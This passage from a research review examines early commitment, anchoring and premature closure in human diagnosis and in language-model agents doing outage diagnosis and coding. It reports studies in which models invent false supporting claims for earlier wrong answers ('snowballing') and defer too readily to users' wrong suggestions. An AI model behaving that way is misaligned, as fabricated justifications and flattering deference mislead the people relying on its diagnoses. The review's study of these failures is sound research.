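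As a rough calculation, suppose that people miss 6 percent of the steps with the right list and 23 percent without it, and that only 40 percent of them recognize the emergency. If the rest do as well as they would from memory, the average share of steps missed is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 23, or about 16 percent. The real figure could be higher, because a wrong list may lead people through useless steps. Logsdail's consultant was already treating her for anaphylaxis, and an anaphylaxis checklist might have made that treatment more thorough without helping her, unless it included a check of the breathing tube.

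### Aids that start from symptoms

Some crisis manuals also have pages headed "low oxygen" or "low blood pressure," which list immediate actions and then possible causes to consider. A resident who blames asthma for a patient's falling oxygen can open the low-oxygen page without first doubting that diagnosis, and will find a blocked breathing tube among the other possible causes.

The best evidence on entering symptoms first is Kerstholt and Passenier's comparison of two decision aids. Students who had to enter the symptoms took fewer incorrect actions, possibly because doing so made them look at all the readings. Both aids gave the same advice, so the experiment compared two ways of using an aid and didn't test whether either could overturn a wrong diagnosis.

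Nuclear plants made a similar change after Three Mile Island by adopting emergency procedures that tell crews how to respond to symptoms, whatever the cause. Roth's study showed that these procedures can protect a reactor even when the crew's diagnosis is wrong, but they can also leave a crew following the wrong instructions with no written route to the right ones. Symptom-based aids can therefore fail when they omit a cause or a route between causes.

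### Right diagnoses that people abandon

A remedy that makes people revise more readily could also make them abandon some correct diagnoses, as the model of vagabonding suggests. The trials described here do little to measure this. The trials of checklists and shift advisors scored steps and procedures. Trials with written cases usually report average accuracy, which doesn't separate the errors people correct from the ones they introduce.

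Researchers should report separately how often a remedy leads people to correct a wrong diagnosis and how often it leads them to abandon a right one. Suppose a remedy leads people to correct 25 percent of their wrong diagnoses but also to abandon 10 percent of their right ones.

| Right at first, out of 100 | Wrong diagnoses corrected | Right diagnoses abandoned | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
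| 40 | 15 | 4 | 51 |
| 60 | 10 | 6 | 64 |
| 80 | 5 | 8 | 77 |

The remedy helps people whose first diagnosis is right less than about 71 percent of the time and harms those who are right more often. Experimenters studying bias choose cases that mislead people, so their participants probably belong in the first row. Experienced responders dealing with everyday faults may belong in the last row. A trial can therefore show a real benefit from a remedy that would make ordinary work worse.

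Roth's simulator runs come closer to counting both errors, because some crews had a leak and others had only the symptoms of one. A trial could likewise give half the teams a misleading fault and the other half the common fault it resembles, then introduce the remedy at random. It would need many more crews than Roth had, because in a study of ten crews it would be easy to miss that a remedy causes one unnecessary revision in ten.

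## Early commitments in language models

Experimenters can delete or rewrite a language model's first answer and let the model continue to see how that answer affects its conclusion, whereas they can't erase a first diagnosis from an operator's memory. Early answers affect what follows, but some results that look like stubbornness have other explanations.

### How a first answer shapes the rest

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability that it will give the answer x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ to a question q is therefore

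P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × ... × P(xₙ | q, x₁, ..., xₙ₋₁)

After the first token, the probability of each token depends on the model's own output as well as on the question. Suppose a model diagnosing the online shop's outage begins with "The new release caused the errors." In the text that models learn from, reasons for a claim usually follow it, so the model becomes more likely to give reasons to blame the release. The model can't delete its sentence, but it can still write "That was wrong" later.

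*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested two models of the time, ChatGPT and GPT-4, on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. The models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95 percent of the time, although the questions take several steps to work out. Their first answers were often wrong, and they then invented support for them. GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745, which is 9,685. In a separate session, it seemed to recognize that 13 is not a factor.

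In answer snowballing, a model produces further false statements to support an error it has already made. When asked about its own false supporting claims separately, GPT-4 rejected 87 percent of them and ChatGPT rejected 67 percent, so missing knowledge can't explain most of these claims. But the correct answer to these checks was always "no", so a model inclined to say no would have done well on them.

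Asking the models to think step by step before answering greatly reduced their errors. But when GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its reasoning contained snowballed claims about 95 percent of the time.

### What newer models do

In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested snowballing in a controlled experiment with three newer models. They took 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and built on it, replaced that fact, and let the model continue. When the replacement was correct, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 percent. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. When they asked the questions again separately, the models answered only two of the 111 correctly.

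The models therefore mostly lacked the fact and invented details around a wrong one, rather than defending an error they could have recognized. The drop in later errors may also be partly an artifact, because the researchers had picked answers in which a wrong fact led to further claims. Almost any fresh continuation would probably have contained fewer errors. Because the questions concerned obscure facts, the results don't show whether newer models still snowball on things they can check.

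Many models now reason at length before they answer, but this may not prevent early commitment, because a model can also commit itself within its reasoning. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested an open-weight model on a puzzle about getting to a car wash, where the solution depends on noticing that the car has to get there too. Reasoning first seemed to reduce wrong answers, but 31 of the 35 reasoning runs that had committed to no answer had reached their length limit. The benefit disappeared once the model had room to finish. In an example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), gpt-oss-20b declined to answer a question after brief reasoning. When it reasoned for longer, it grew more confident and gave a wrong answer.

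The most detailed recent evidence comes from *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which examined 293 failed attempts at visual puzzles that a model solves by clicking and dragging on a web page. The attempts came from three open-weight models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B, which saw a new screenshot after each action and so had repeated chances to notice a mistake. In 68 percent of the attempts, the decisive error appeared within the first two steps. The models questioned the error at some point in 89.4 percent of the attempts but abandoned it in only 7.5 percent.

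In 58 attempts the model worked out the correct solution, and in 36 of those it went back to its first idea. In one puzzle about where a falling block would land, a model calculated the right cell and stated it as its conclusion. But it was unsure how far the block would fall, so it submitted the cell it had chosen first. In 86 percent of those 36 attempts, the model also described something that was not in the screenshot.

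These figures don't measure how often models correct themselves, because they exclude attempts in which a model noticed its error and solved the puzzle. The study of 100 diagnostic errors had the same limitation. Another limitation is that a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, did the labeling, although a researcher who checked 50 attempts agreed with 92 percent of its labels. Longer reasoning doesn't always entrench errors. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's success on the puzzles from about 30 to 74 percent, though it barely helped Gemini 3.8 Flash.

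### Irrelevant numbers

Experimenters can measure anchoring without a first answer by putting an irrelevant number in the question. Researchers disagree about whether stronger models resist such numbers. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) summarizes the dispute. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) compared 11 models and found that larger models and reasoning models were less susceptible. Takenami and colleagues also found that reasoning models were less susceptible in price negotiations. But *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models, even when the prompt asked them to reason step by step or ignore the number.

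Jhang ran a new test with factual questions. Each prompt included a number, supposedly from an unrelated random-number generator, that was either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. An index measured how far the number moved the model's estimate:

index = ln(estimate after high number / estimate after low number) / ln(high number / low number)

An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the numbers. The high number was always about 2.25 times the low one. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had an index of about 0.95, so its estimates with the high number were about 2.15 times those with the low one. The much larger gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.04, so its estimates differed by about 3 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also showed small effects.

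This result may not support the view that stronger models resist anchors, because GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of the questions, and a model that can recall the answer doesn't need a hint. Confidence may matter more than size. Earlier work by Owusu and Feldman found that confident models could resist an anchor even when they were wrong, while unconfident models remained susceptible even when they were accurate. If confidence does matter more, both sides of the dispute could be right, since a stronger model is confident about more questions but still finds some hard. An unfamiliar outage is probably one of the hard cases for an agent.

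In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for anchoring inside four Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Before each multiple-choice question, they put a sentence about a slot machine that contained either a number or a row of X's. They kept selected parts of the network in the state produced by the X's version, set everything else to the state produced by the number version, and measured how much of the model's original preference for the correct answer remained.

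Connections between components accounted for the effect much better than individual components. The important connections lay in the middle to late layers in Qwen and earlier in Llama, and within each model they were similar for high and low numbers. There seems to be no single biased component that engineers could remove, and a fix for one model family may not work for another. It is unknown whether an early diagnosis affects a model through the same connections as an irrelevant number.

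In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjusted two larger models' internal activity while the models ran, which cut biased responses by 26 to 32 percent. But the adjustment for the group of biases that includes anchoring lowered the Qwen model's scores on tests of general ability by up to 19 percentage points. Warning models about these biases in the prompt made their answers slightly worse.

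### Which evidence comes first

The first clue in an incident is usually relevant, unlike a random number from a slot machine, but it may still point to the wrong cause. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) asked ten models questions about invented people and events and gave them a small collection of documents to search. The first page of results contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer, and one irrelevant document. The researchers changed only the order of the two documents that supported an answer.

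Nine of the ten models adopted the wrong answer more often when the wrong document came first. The increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points (GLM-5) to 66 points (MiniMax M2.5). For the tenth, Claude Fable 5, too many responses were missing to be sure whether the order raised or lowered the rate. When the models instead received all the relevant documents at once, order had no detectable effect in nine of the ten.

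These results don't establish that searching makes models more prone to anchoring, because the two tasks also differed in other ways. The first page of results was evenly split, and an agent had only three tool calls for searching and reading. In the example that Xiao and Yu print, the full set contains three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one. A model that received all five could therefore side with the majority, while an agent that stopped at the first page saw equal support for both answers. Choosing the first of two equally supported answers is arbitrary, but it doesn't mean ignoring stronger evidence. Declining to choose would be more sensible, and GLM-5 did so in 89 percent of trials.

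When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the document supporting the right answer in 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong answer in those trials, but did so in 43 percent of the other 142. Its errors came from premature closure, since it settled on an answer without opening that document. MiniMax M2.5 opened the same document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong answer in about two-thirds of them, so getting it to read more would not have been enough.

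Xiao and Yu also tested whether failed work keeps an agent on the wrong path. They gave agents a fabricated record of ten searches along a dead-end trail, then told them to continue. Without any record, Qwen3-Next moved to a productive line of search every time. It did so in 87 percent of trials after an equally long but neutral record, and in only 23.5 percent after the dead-end record. Compared with the neutral record, the dead-end record lowered the rate much less in seven other models, by 3.6 to 17.4 points, and caused no further drop in MiniMax M2.5.

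It made no detectable difference whether the record described the work as the agent's own or as someone else's. These agents apparently continued the earlier work because of the text in front of them, not because of attachment to their own work. An agent that inherits notes about a dead end may therefore be as likely to keep pursuing it as the agent that wrote them.

### Questions with no right answer

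A model may also answer because it treats every question as answerable. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested this at Stanford with 250 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They removed the correct option from each question and told five models to choose the best answer or abstain if none was appropriate. Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose an answer in 55 percent of cases, the lowest rate of the five, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 81 percent, the highest.

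A prompt that encouraged caution reduced the average from about 70 to 48 percent. Four of the five models lost almost no accuracy on intact questions. Grok 3 improved the most on the altered questions, from 75 to 29 percent, but got more of the intact ones wrong.

Handler and colleagues call this premature closure, but a multiple-choice question gives the model nothing more to investigate. Exam questions also nearly always have a right answer, so choosing the least bad option is a reasonable habit that fails here. Their open-ended questions are closer to real diagnosis, because the model could ask for more information. The models gave specific guidance too early in 73 to 96 percent of cases when a question was vague but seemed low in risk, and in 5 to 36 percent when a vague question contained signs of urgency. So the models could hold back, but did so mostly when the danger was obvious.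 Many outages also begin with a vague complaint that seems minor.

### A leukemia diagnosis in three rounds

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested models under conditions closer to those of a developing incident. They gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, each in three rounds. In every round, a model could request test results one at a time before committing to a diagnosis and treatment.

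Of 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6 percent) were still not fully right in the last round. Of 307 that were right at first, 156 (50.8 percent) were no longer fully right by then. The models seem to have both stuck with wrong diagnoses and abandoned right ones.

Case 3, which involved a patient whose acute myeloid leukemia had returned, shows why these figures need careful interpretation. In the first round, an outpatient visit with only basic tests, 29 models gave the expected diagnosis of myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone-marrow disorder that can turn into leukemia. In the second round, on a hospital ward, models could request biopsies and scans. The third round added genetic results and the patient's treatment history. By then models had correctly updated their diagnosis to acute myeloid leukemia. But full credit also required the exact subtype, the pattern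 of chromosome damage and the risk category, and 26 of the 29 omitted at least one of these. The study counts those 26 as having deteriorated, although they had revised their diagnosis in the right direction.

The same problem affects the 212 cases that never recovered, because a model could improve its diagnosis every round and still fall short of a standard that kept rising. Braitsch and colleagues also write that wrong diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of right ones, but by their own counts the rates were 65.6 and 49.2 percent, or about 1.3 times as high. Models also varied widely, with Claude Opus 4.5 correcting all six of its initial errors and Qwen3 Next 80B correcting one of 14.

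The study's evidence of premature closure is stronger. Models obtained about 57 percent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 percent in the third, when the genetic results became available. Models that obtained more of the information tended to score higher overall. This may be because more capable models ask better questions, but no model can reliably name a genetic subtype without the genetic results.

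### Failure to revise, or willingness to answer?

Many of these experiments can't show fixation, because the model had taken no position or met no evidence against it.

| Experiment | Had the model taken a position? | Did it then meet contrary evidence? | What the result mainly shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant numbers (Jhang) | No | No | Anchoring |
| MedQA without the right option (Handler and colleagues) | No | No | Willingness to answer |
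| Replaced facts (Sadi and colleagues) | Yes | No | Later claims depend on the first |
| Order of search results (Xiao and Yu) | Not necessarily | Sometimes, but of equal weight | Anchoring and stopping early |
| Blood-cancer cases (Braitsch and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, if it asked | Stopping early, and some failure to revise |
| Dead-end record (Xiao and Yu) | Yes, a line of search | Yes, repeated failure | Failure to revise |
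| Visual puzzles (Ding and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, in the screenshots | Failure to revise |

The last two rows are the best evidence that models fixate, but neither shows how often they do so in ordinary work, because the researchers wrote the dead-end record themselves and the puzzle figures come only from failures.

### Giving way under pushback

Models also give up answers too easily. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured both tendencies in one experiment. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and answered again. In half the conditions, the researchers hid the first model's initial answer from it.

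Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1 percent of trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5 percent when it couldn't. Some of the changes when the answer was hidden were random variation, since the model had to choose again. But when the answer was visible and the advice agreed with it or was blank, the model never changed it. Seeing its earlier answer made the model more likely to repeat it, even when nothing new supported it.

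Opposing advice had the reverse effect. Kumaran and colleagues used the same kind of odds calculation as for the shop's disk alert to work out how far each piece of advice should have moved a model. The models gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed.

Suppose a model is 80 percent sure of its answer (odds of 4 to 1), and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. The odds should fall to 12 to 7, so the model should keep its answer with 63 percent confidence. If it counts the objection twice, its confidence drops to 42 percent and it switches to the answer that is less likely to be right. A model that does this repeatedly will abandon more correct answers than wrong ones.

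The models in that study, which also included GPT-4o and o1-preview, are now old, but some newer ones also defer too much to users. In another of Xiao and Yu's tests, the user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. Accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with the same questions without a suggestion. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

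The user made the suggestion before the agent had answered, so it wasn't quite pushback, and the agents did not simply agree with it. GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved documents against the suggestion 55.5 points less often, partly because it tended to search for the suggested name and the search tool matched keywords. A doctor who suspects heart failure and asks only about swollen ankles does something similar. Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading answer helped several of them, but MiniMax M2.5 opened more documents that contradicted its answer and became 10.5 points less accurate.

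Correct suggestions generally improved accuracy, so ignoring users would not solve the problem. An engineer who asks an agent "Are you sure it's the database?" may lead it to drop a wrong diagnosis or a right one. It is less clear how much an agent will revise its diagnosis when a log contradicts it, because the advice in Kumaran's experiment came with a stated accuracy, whereas an agent reading a log has to judge for itself how much weight to give the entry.

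## Agents that diagnose cloud outages

Large websites typically consist of microservices, small programs that run separately and call one another over a network. If one breaks, those that depend on it start to fail too, so an agent diagnosing an outage may have to read logs from many programs to find the fault that caused the other failures. Engineers call this root-cause analysis.

### Why cloud faults mislead

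The service with the most errors is often failing because of a fault in another service. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a drill in a demonstration online shop, where a cart service calls an inventory service. The inventory service's address no longer led to any running copy of the program, so the cart's calls to it failed and the cart's error rate rose about nineteenfold. The inventory service logged no errors because no requests reached it. Its main symptom was a fall in traffic from about 1,450 requests a minute to none.

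This is a garden-path problem. An agent that looks for errors will find the cart first, and the inventory service seems healthy unless the agent notices that it has gone quiet. The agent can find the real fault by reading the error messages in the cart's log, which show that the inventory service is refusing connections.

Diagnosis can get harder as the fault passes through more services. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), an agent running the model Qwen3.5-Plus named the right service in 85.5 percent of incidents with the shortest causal chains and 57.1 percent of those with the longest. The same agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such decline. Judging from the percentages, only about 21 of the 500 incidents had the longest chains, so the comparison is rough.

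### Sixteen reasoning failures

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, January 2026) reported 48,000 runs with six open-weight models: Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3, two sizes of Qwen 3, Command R+ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Each run gave a model the alerts from one fault in a demonstration system and asked for the three most likely causes. In the first workflow, the model answered immediately. In the second, it alternated between reasoning and calling tools. In the third, it wrote a plan and carried it out step by step, adjusting it along the way. DeepSeek-R1 could not call tools, so it was tested only in the first workflow.

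GPT-5 then read 3,073 of the runs and labeled them with any of 16 reasoning failures. Four were most clearly associated with wrong answers. One was "anchoring bias", which covered agents that considered fewer than two reasonable alternatives or didn't follow through on checks they had planned. That is closer to premature closure than to anchoring. Another, "failure to update belief", is closer to fixation. In the example GPT-5 received, an agent claims that a cache is discarding data, a later check shows the cache working normally, and the agent still blames the cache in its final answer. The other two were repeating the same planning without progress and choosing evidence arbitrarily, for instance by ignoring the earliest or most frequent alerts.

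Riddell and colleagues compared runs with and without each failure using the risk difference and the relative risk. The risk difference is the share of correct answers among runs with the failure minus the share among runs without it. The relative risk is the first share divided by the second. A fall from 90 to 75 percent and a fall from 20 to 5 percent both give a risk difference of −15 points, but the relative risks are 0.83 and 0.25. For each of the four failures, the share of correct answers was at least 15 points lower in runs with the failure, and the relative risk was below 0.55.

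These figures don't show that anchoring caused the errors. Suppose a strong model is right in 40 percent of its runs and a weak one in 10 percent, whether or not they anchor, but the weak model anchors much more often. When the two models' runs are combined, those with anchoring would be wrong more often, even though anchoring had no effect on accuracy.

| | Anchored runs | Correct | Other runs | Correct |
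|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| Weak model | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Both together | 100 | 16 (16%) | 100 | 34 (34%) |

For both models together, the risk difference is −18 points and the relative risk is 0.47. Anchoring would therefore meet both thresholds even though it caused no errors. This effect may be partly present in the real data, because Llama 3.2, the least accurate model overall, was one of the two models that GPT-5 most often labeled with anchoring and similar failures. Hard faults could have the same effect if they make agents both anchor and fail.

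The scoring may also exaggerate the association, since a run counted as correct if any of its three hypotheses was right. In the smaller of the two test systems, someone guessing at random would find the faulty component 10 percent of the time with one guess and 30 percent of the time with three different guesses. An agent that names the same component three times is effectively making one guess. Among random guessers, this alone would produce a risk difference of −20 percentage points and a relative risk of 0.33.

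Hindsight bias is another problem, because GPT-5 apparently knew the true cause of each fault. Its instructions were to treat the answer only as context and not to label a failure merely because the agent was wrong. Such instructions do little to reduce hindsight bias in people, and whether they work better for a model is unclear. Two of the researchers checked 30 labeled runs, and agreement was 0.92, where 1 is perfect, but high agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias.

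It is more plausible that failing to update caused errors, since an answer based on a disproved claim is unlikely to be right. To establish this, an experimenter would have to give the same model the same fault with and without an early wrong hypothesis in its context, much as Xiao and Yu did with their record of dead-end searches.

Riddell and colleagues did run one similar experiment, withholding one type of alert at a time. Accuracy often improved when they removed alerts about calls between services. These alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models had focused on which service called which, overlooking other connections such as two programs sharing a machine. Only the input changed, so this is better evidence that prominent but unhelpful signals cause errors. It doesn't show that the models had settled on a diagnosis and failed to revise it.

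Repetition was more strongly associated with wrong answers in the workflow that began with a plan than in the one that alternated reasoning and tool calls. This is surprising because the planning workflow gives the model a chance to revise after every step. But the two smallest models failed to finish in that workflow 77 and 87 percent of the time, so the repetition may reflect a task that was too complicated for them.

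### How often agents kept an early clue

Lu and colleagues (August 2026) had a better standard for judging persistence. They analyzed 5,000 trajectories from 500 incidents in a demonstration train-booking system. For each incident, they worked out the path the fault had taken between services and the evidence that would have confirmed it, so they could compare what an agent should have checked with what it did check.

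The trajectories came from nine frameworks, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. All nine ran Qwen3.5-Plus, and one of them, ThinkDepth.ai, also ran Sonnet 4.6. Two researchers coded the 154 runs in which ThinkDepth.ai gave a wrong answer, and their codes were identical for 144. They agreed far more closely than Zwaan's physicians did, probably because they were comparing recorded queries with a list of expected evidence. However, they had developed their codes from the same failed runs.

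The codes fall into three families. An agent may fail to gather the decisive evidence, misread it, or reason in a way that the evidence doesn't support. The table shows some of the codes. One run can have several.

| Failure | Family | Sonnet 4.6 (50 failed runs) | Qwen3.5-Plus (104 failed runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison with the period before the fault | Not gathered | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| No check of a specific resource, such as memory | Not gathered | 34.0% | 63.5% |
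| Too much trust in the loudest signal | Misread | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Silence or missing data taken as a sign of health | Misread | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Misunderstood what the data meant for the service | Misread | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Early anchor kept after conflicting evidence | Unsupported reasoning | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Invented cause that the data could not describe | Unsupported reasoning | 82.0% | 20.2% |

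Lu and colleagues call the sixth failure "anchor lock," which is almost exactly what this report means by fixation. Each model worked on all 500 incidents, and anchor lock occurred in 14 of Sonnet's failed runs (2.8 percent of all its runs) and 36 of Qwen's (7.2 percent). It was a real problem but not the main one, since both models misread what they found more often than they showed anchor lock, and Qwen also failed to look more often.

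The coders examined only failures, so the figures don't show how often an agent kept its first idea despite conflicting evidence and turned out to be right. The list of codes also has no entry for abandoning a correct diagnosis. In one published example that comes close, the agent reached the faulty service at steps 37 to 40 but did not inspect its metrics, the measurements that would have shown the fault. It then rechecked the symptom and reported the affected service as the cause. The agent resembles Rudolph's residents who probably thought of the mucus plug but did not test the idea, although it may never have suspected the service it visited.

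### Searches that don't change direction

The trajectories also show whether agents used what they found. Sonnet acted at least partly on the previous result in 54.3 percent of its rounds, compared with 24.9 percent for Qwen. After an initial look at the symptoms, Sonnet turned to specific resources, such as the memory of a named service, in 82.8 percent of its runs, compared with 16.6 percent for Qwen. Qwen was more likely to repeat the same type of query. About once per run, it made five queries in a row that followed requests from service to service, which was roughly eight or more times as often as Sonnet did.

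Failed runs were longer than successful ones with both models. Qwen averaged 50.7 rounds when it failed and 43.1 when it succeeded, and Sonnet averaged 38.2 and 30.5. Harder incidents probably explain some of the difference. In failed runs, agents also wandered to unrelated services, returned to the fault's route and left again, and were more likely to ignore a result. The wandering looks more like vagabonding than fixation. Telling such an agent to consider more possibilities could make the wandering worse, but telling it to use the last result before making another query would address both problems.

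### The Ad service and the slow disk

In another of Lu and colleagues' examples, the agent never examined the place where the fault was. The agent was again ThinkDepth.ai, this time running Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, and the system was an online shop with a separate database. The experimenters disturbed the disk of tidb-tikv-0, one of the machines that store the database's contents. This slowed the machine's reads and writes, so services that needed its data had to wait. The only symptom in the services was that the slowest requests took even longer.

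The agent first had to choose which abnormal signal to follow. It gave too much weight to the loudest one and picked the Ad service, which was always noisy. It didn't compare the service's behavior during the incident with its behavior beforehand, which would have shown that the noise was nothing new. It also didn't check whether the timing of the proposed cause fitted the incident.

To find the fault, the agent then had to move down from the services to the machines beneath them. It made no specific check of resources such as disks, and it did not narrow its search to individual components. It also gave up on one source of evidence after having trouble with a tool. The agent never got below the level of the services, so it had no chance of finding the disk. (With an added set of checks called DiagGuard, it did reach tidb-tikv-0.)

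Lu and colleagues describe the agent as anchored on the Ad service but did not give this run the code "anchor lock". This is consistent, because the code requires conflicting evidence and the agent hadn't collected any. The run is a clear case of anchoring followed by premature closure. Whether it is also fixation depends on which checks the agent could fairly have been expected to make. Comparing a signal with its normal level is routine for an engineer and takes an agent one query, so there is a good case that the agent missed an opportunity to revise its diagnosis.

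Without the added checks, the same agent usually missed disk faults, finding only 2.1 percent of those in that set of incidents. Many of the incidents occurred below the service level and set off no service alarm, so the agent had little to start from.

### Agents that choose their own steps

Designers might try to prevent such failures by prescribing the steps of the investigation, as a written procedure does for a reactor crew. In October 2026, Bi and colleagues compared five published agents that work this way with three simple setups on 90 incidents. In one setup, the model answered from a package of evidence, and in another it wrote its own database queries. The third was OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which wrote its own analysis programs. On three mid-priced models (GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5), the simple setups ranked the right cause first in 65 to 77 percent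 of cases, compared with 16 to 53 percent for the published agents.

In the drill with the silent inventory service, two agents stopped too soon because of how they were programmed. FoA, a published agent, selects a written procedure and follows its steps. It selected a general procedure that never reads logs, and its judging component declared the cart to be the cause in the first round. mABC followed the chain of calls from the first alert and examined only the calls that each service received. It also stopped at the cart, because this method cannot detect a service that receives no calls.

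The database agent ran the same model, GPT-6 Luna, and saw the same misleading symptom. At step 12 it found that the cart was failing. At step 14 it searched the logs and found 1,291 lines in which the inventory service had refused the cart's connections. It then saw the inventory service's traffic drop to nothing, and at step 31 it named that service as the cause. So FoA's error probably didn't come from the model fixating on its first idea. Written procedures failed some of Roth's crews in a similar way.

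This comparison was somewhat unfair to FoA. Its designers expected each alert to state the type of fault, which would have helped it choose a procedure, but Bi and colleagues withheld the fault type because it would have revealed part of the answer. FoA also did better than the simple setups on the collection of incidents this drill came from. Among the published agents, those with more prescribed steps were not consistently less accurate. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that prescribed steps cause the errors, which would require removing the steps from one agent and retesting it.

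However, Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern. With Qwen3.5-Plus, three frameworks that left the investigation open correctly diagnosed 78 to 80 percent of incidents. OpenRCA's agent, which answers as soon as it can, correctly diagnosed 47 percent, after an average of 6.4 rounds. In later tests on other incidents, the mix of failures depended more on the framework than on the model. The results in the table above fit that last finding less well, since Sonnet and Qwen failed quite differently in the same framework.

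### When agents first look at the true cause

Bi and colleagues also recorded the step at which an agent first queried the component at fault. The table gives typical figures for the database agent running on GPT-6 Luna and on a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Model and reasoning effort | Actions per case | Step of the first query about the true cause |
|---|---|---|
| Luna, medium | 30 | 17 |
| Luna, maximum | 52 | 22 |
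| Sol, medium | 25 | 14 |

With more reasoning effort, Luna took 22 more actions, and its first query about the true cause came five steps later than it did with less effort. Most of the extra actions therefore seem to have followed that query. Across the comparisons of effort, accuracy rose by only 2 to 4 points. Bi and colleagues conclude that the extra effort mostly added queries that the model did not use to change its answer.

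Replacing Luna with Sol raised accuracy by 14 points for the database agent and 18 for Codex. Sol queried the true cause in at most five more cases per hundred, so most of its advantage came from how it used the evidence. Checking the right component was also not enough when the fault was in a whole machine. Agents mentioned the right machine in 85 to 90 percent of those runs but mostly blamed a program running on it.

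An agent that keeps its answer may be correct rather than fixated. Sol with the database agent was right 84 percent of the time, so when more queries left its answer unchanged, the answer was usually correct. The query records also don't show what an agent believed at each step. An experimenter could find out by stopping copies of a run after every five steps, asking each copy for its current diagnosis, and counting the changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

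Luna often solved a case in one attempt and failed it in another. When Bi and colleagues gave it each case three times, this happened in about a third of the cases with the database agent, and also with Codex. With Sol, it happened in 7 or 8 percent. Luna could evidently find the answer in the cases it solved only some of the time, so a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain its failures.

### Stronger models

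Lu and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-Plus, Sonnet 4.6 and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, which date from early 2026 or before, and Riddell and colleagues tested even weaker models. Bi and colleagues included much stronger models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which ranked the right cause first in 86.7 percent of cases when running in Codex. Their budget did not cover Fable, Opus or Argon.

That study did not code the failures for anchoring or ignored evidence, so it shows that stronger models make fewer errors but not whether they fixate less. Astra failed on 12 of the 90 cases in Codex. It would be easy to check those 12 trajectories for anchor lock, but a reliable estimate of how often it happens would need many more incidents hard enough for such a model to get wrong.

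## Coding agents that repair the wrong problem

Coding agents must repair a fault as well as find it, so each attempted repair also tests their diagnosis, much as each treatment did for Rudolph's residents. The result often comes back within seconds as an error message or a failed test, yet agents can spend most of a run on repairs that have no chance of working.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs in which agents worked on 89 tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Of these runs, 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. The study tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in each of three frameworks. This improves on earlier studies that gave each framework a different model, which made it impossible to tell whether the model or the framework explained a difference, as Rombaut (2026) points out in *Inside the Scaffold*.

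### Three points in a failed run

Zhao and colleagues marked three steps in each failed run. One is the decisive error, the mistake that determined the eventual failure, which may not be the agent's first. Another is lock-in, the point after which the agent never got back on track. The third is the first visible sign that something had gone wrong.

Failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign of the error at about step 16. Agents thus tended to make the decisive error about a quarter of the way through the run, well before it became visible.

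The chance to recover was usually shorter than the gap between the first two medians. In the median run, lock-in came only one step after the decisive error, and in 39 percent of runs it came immediately. But 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

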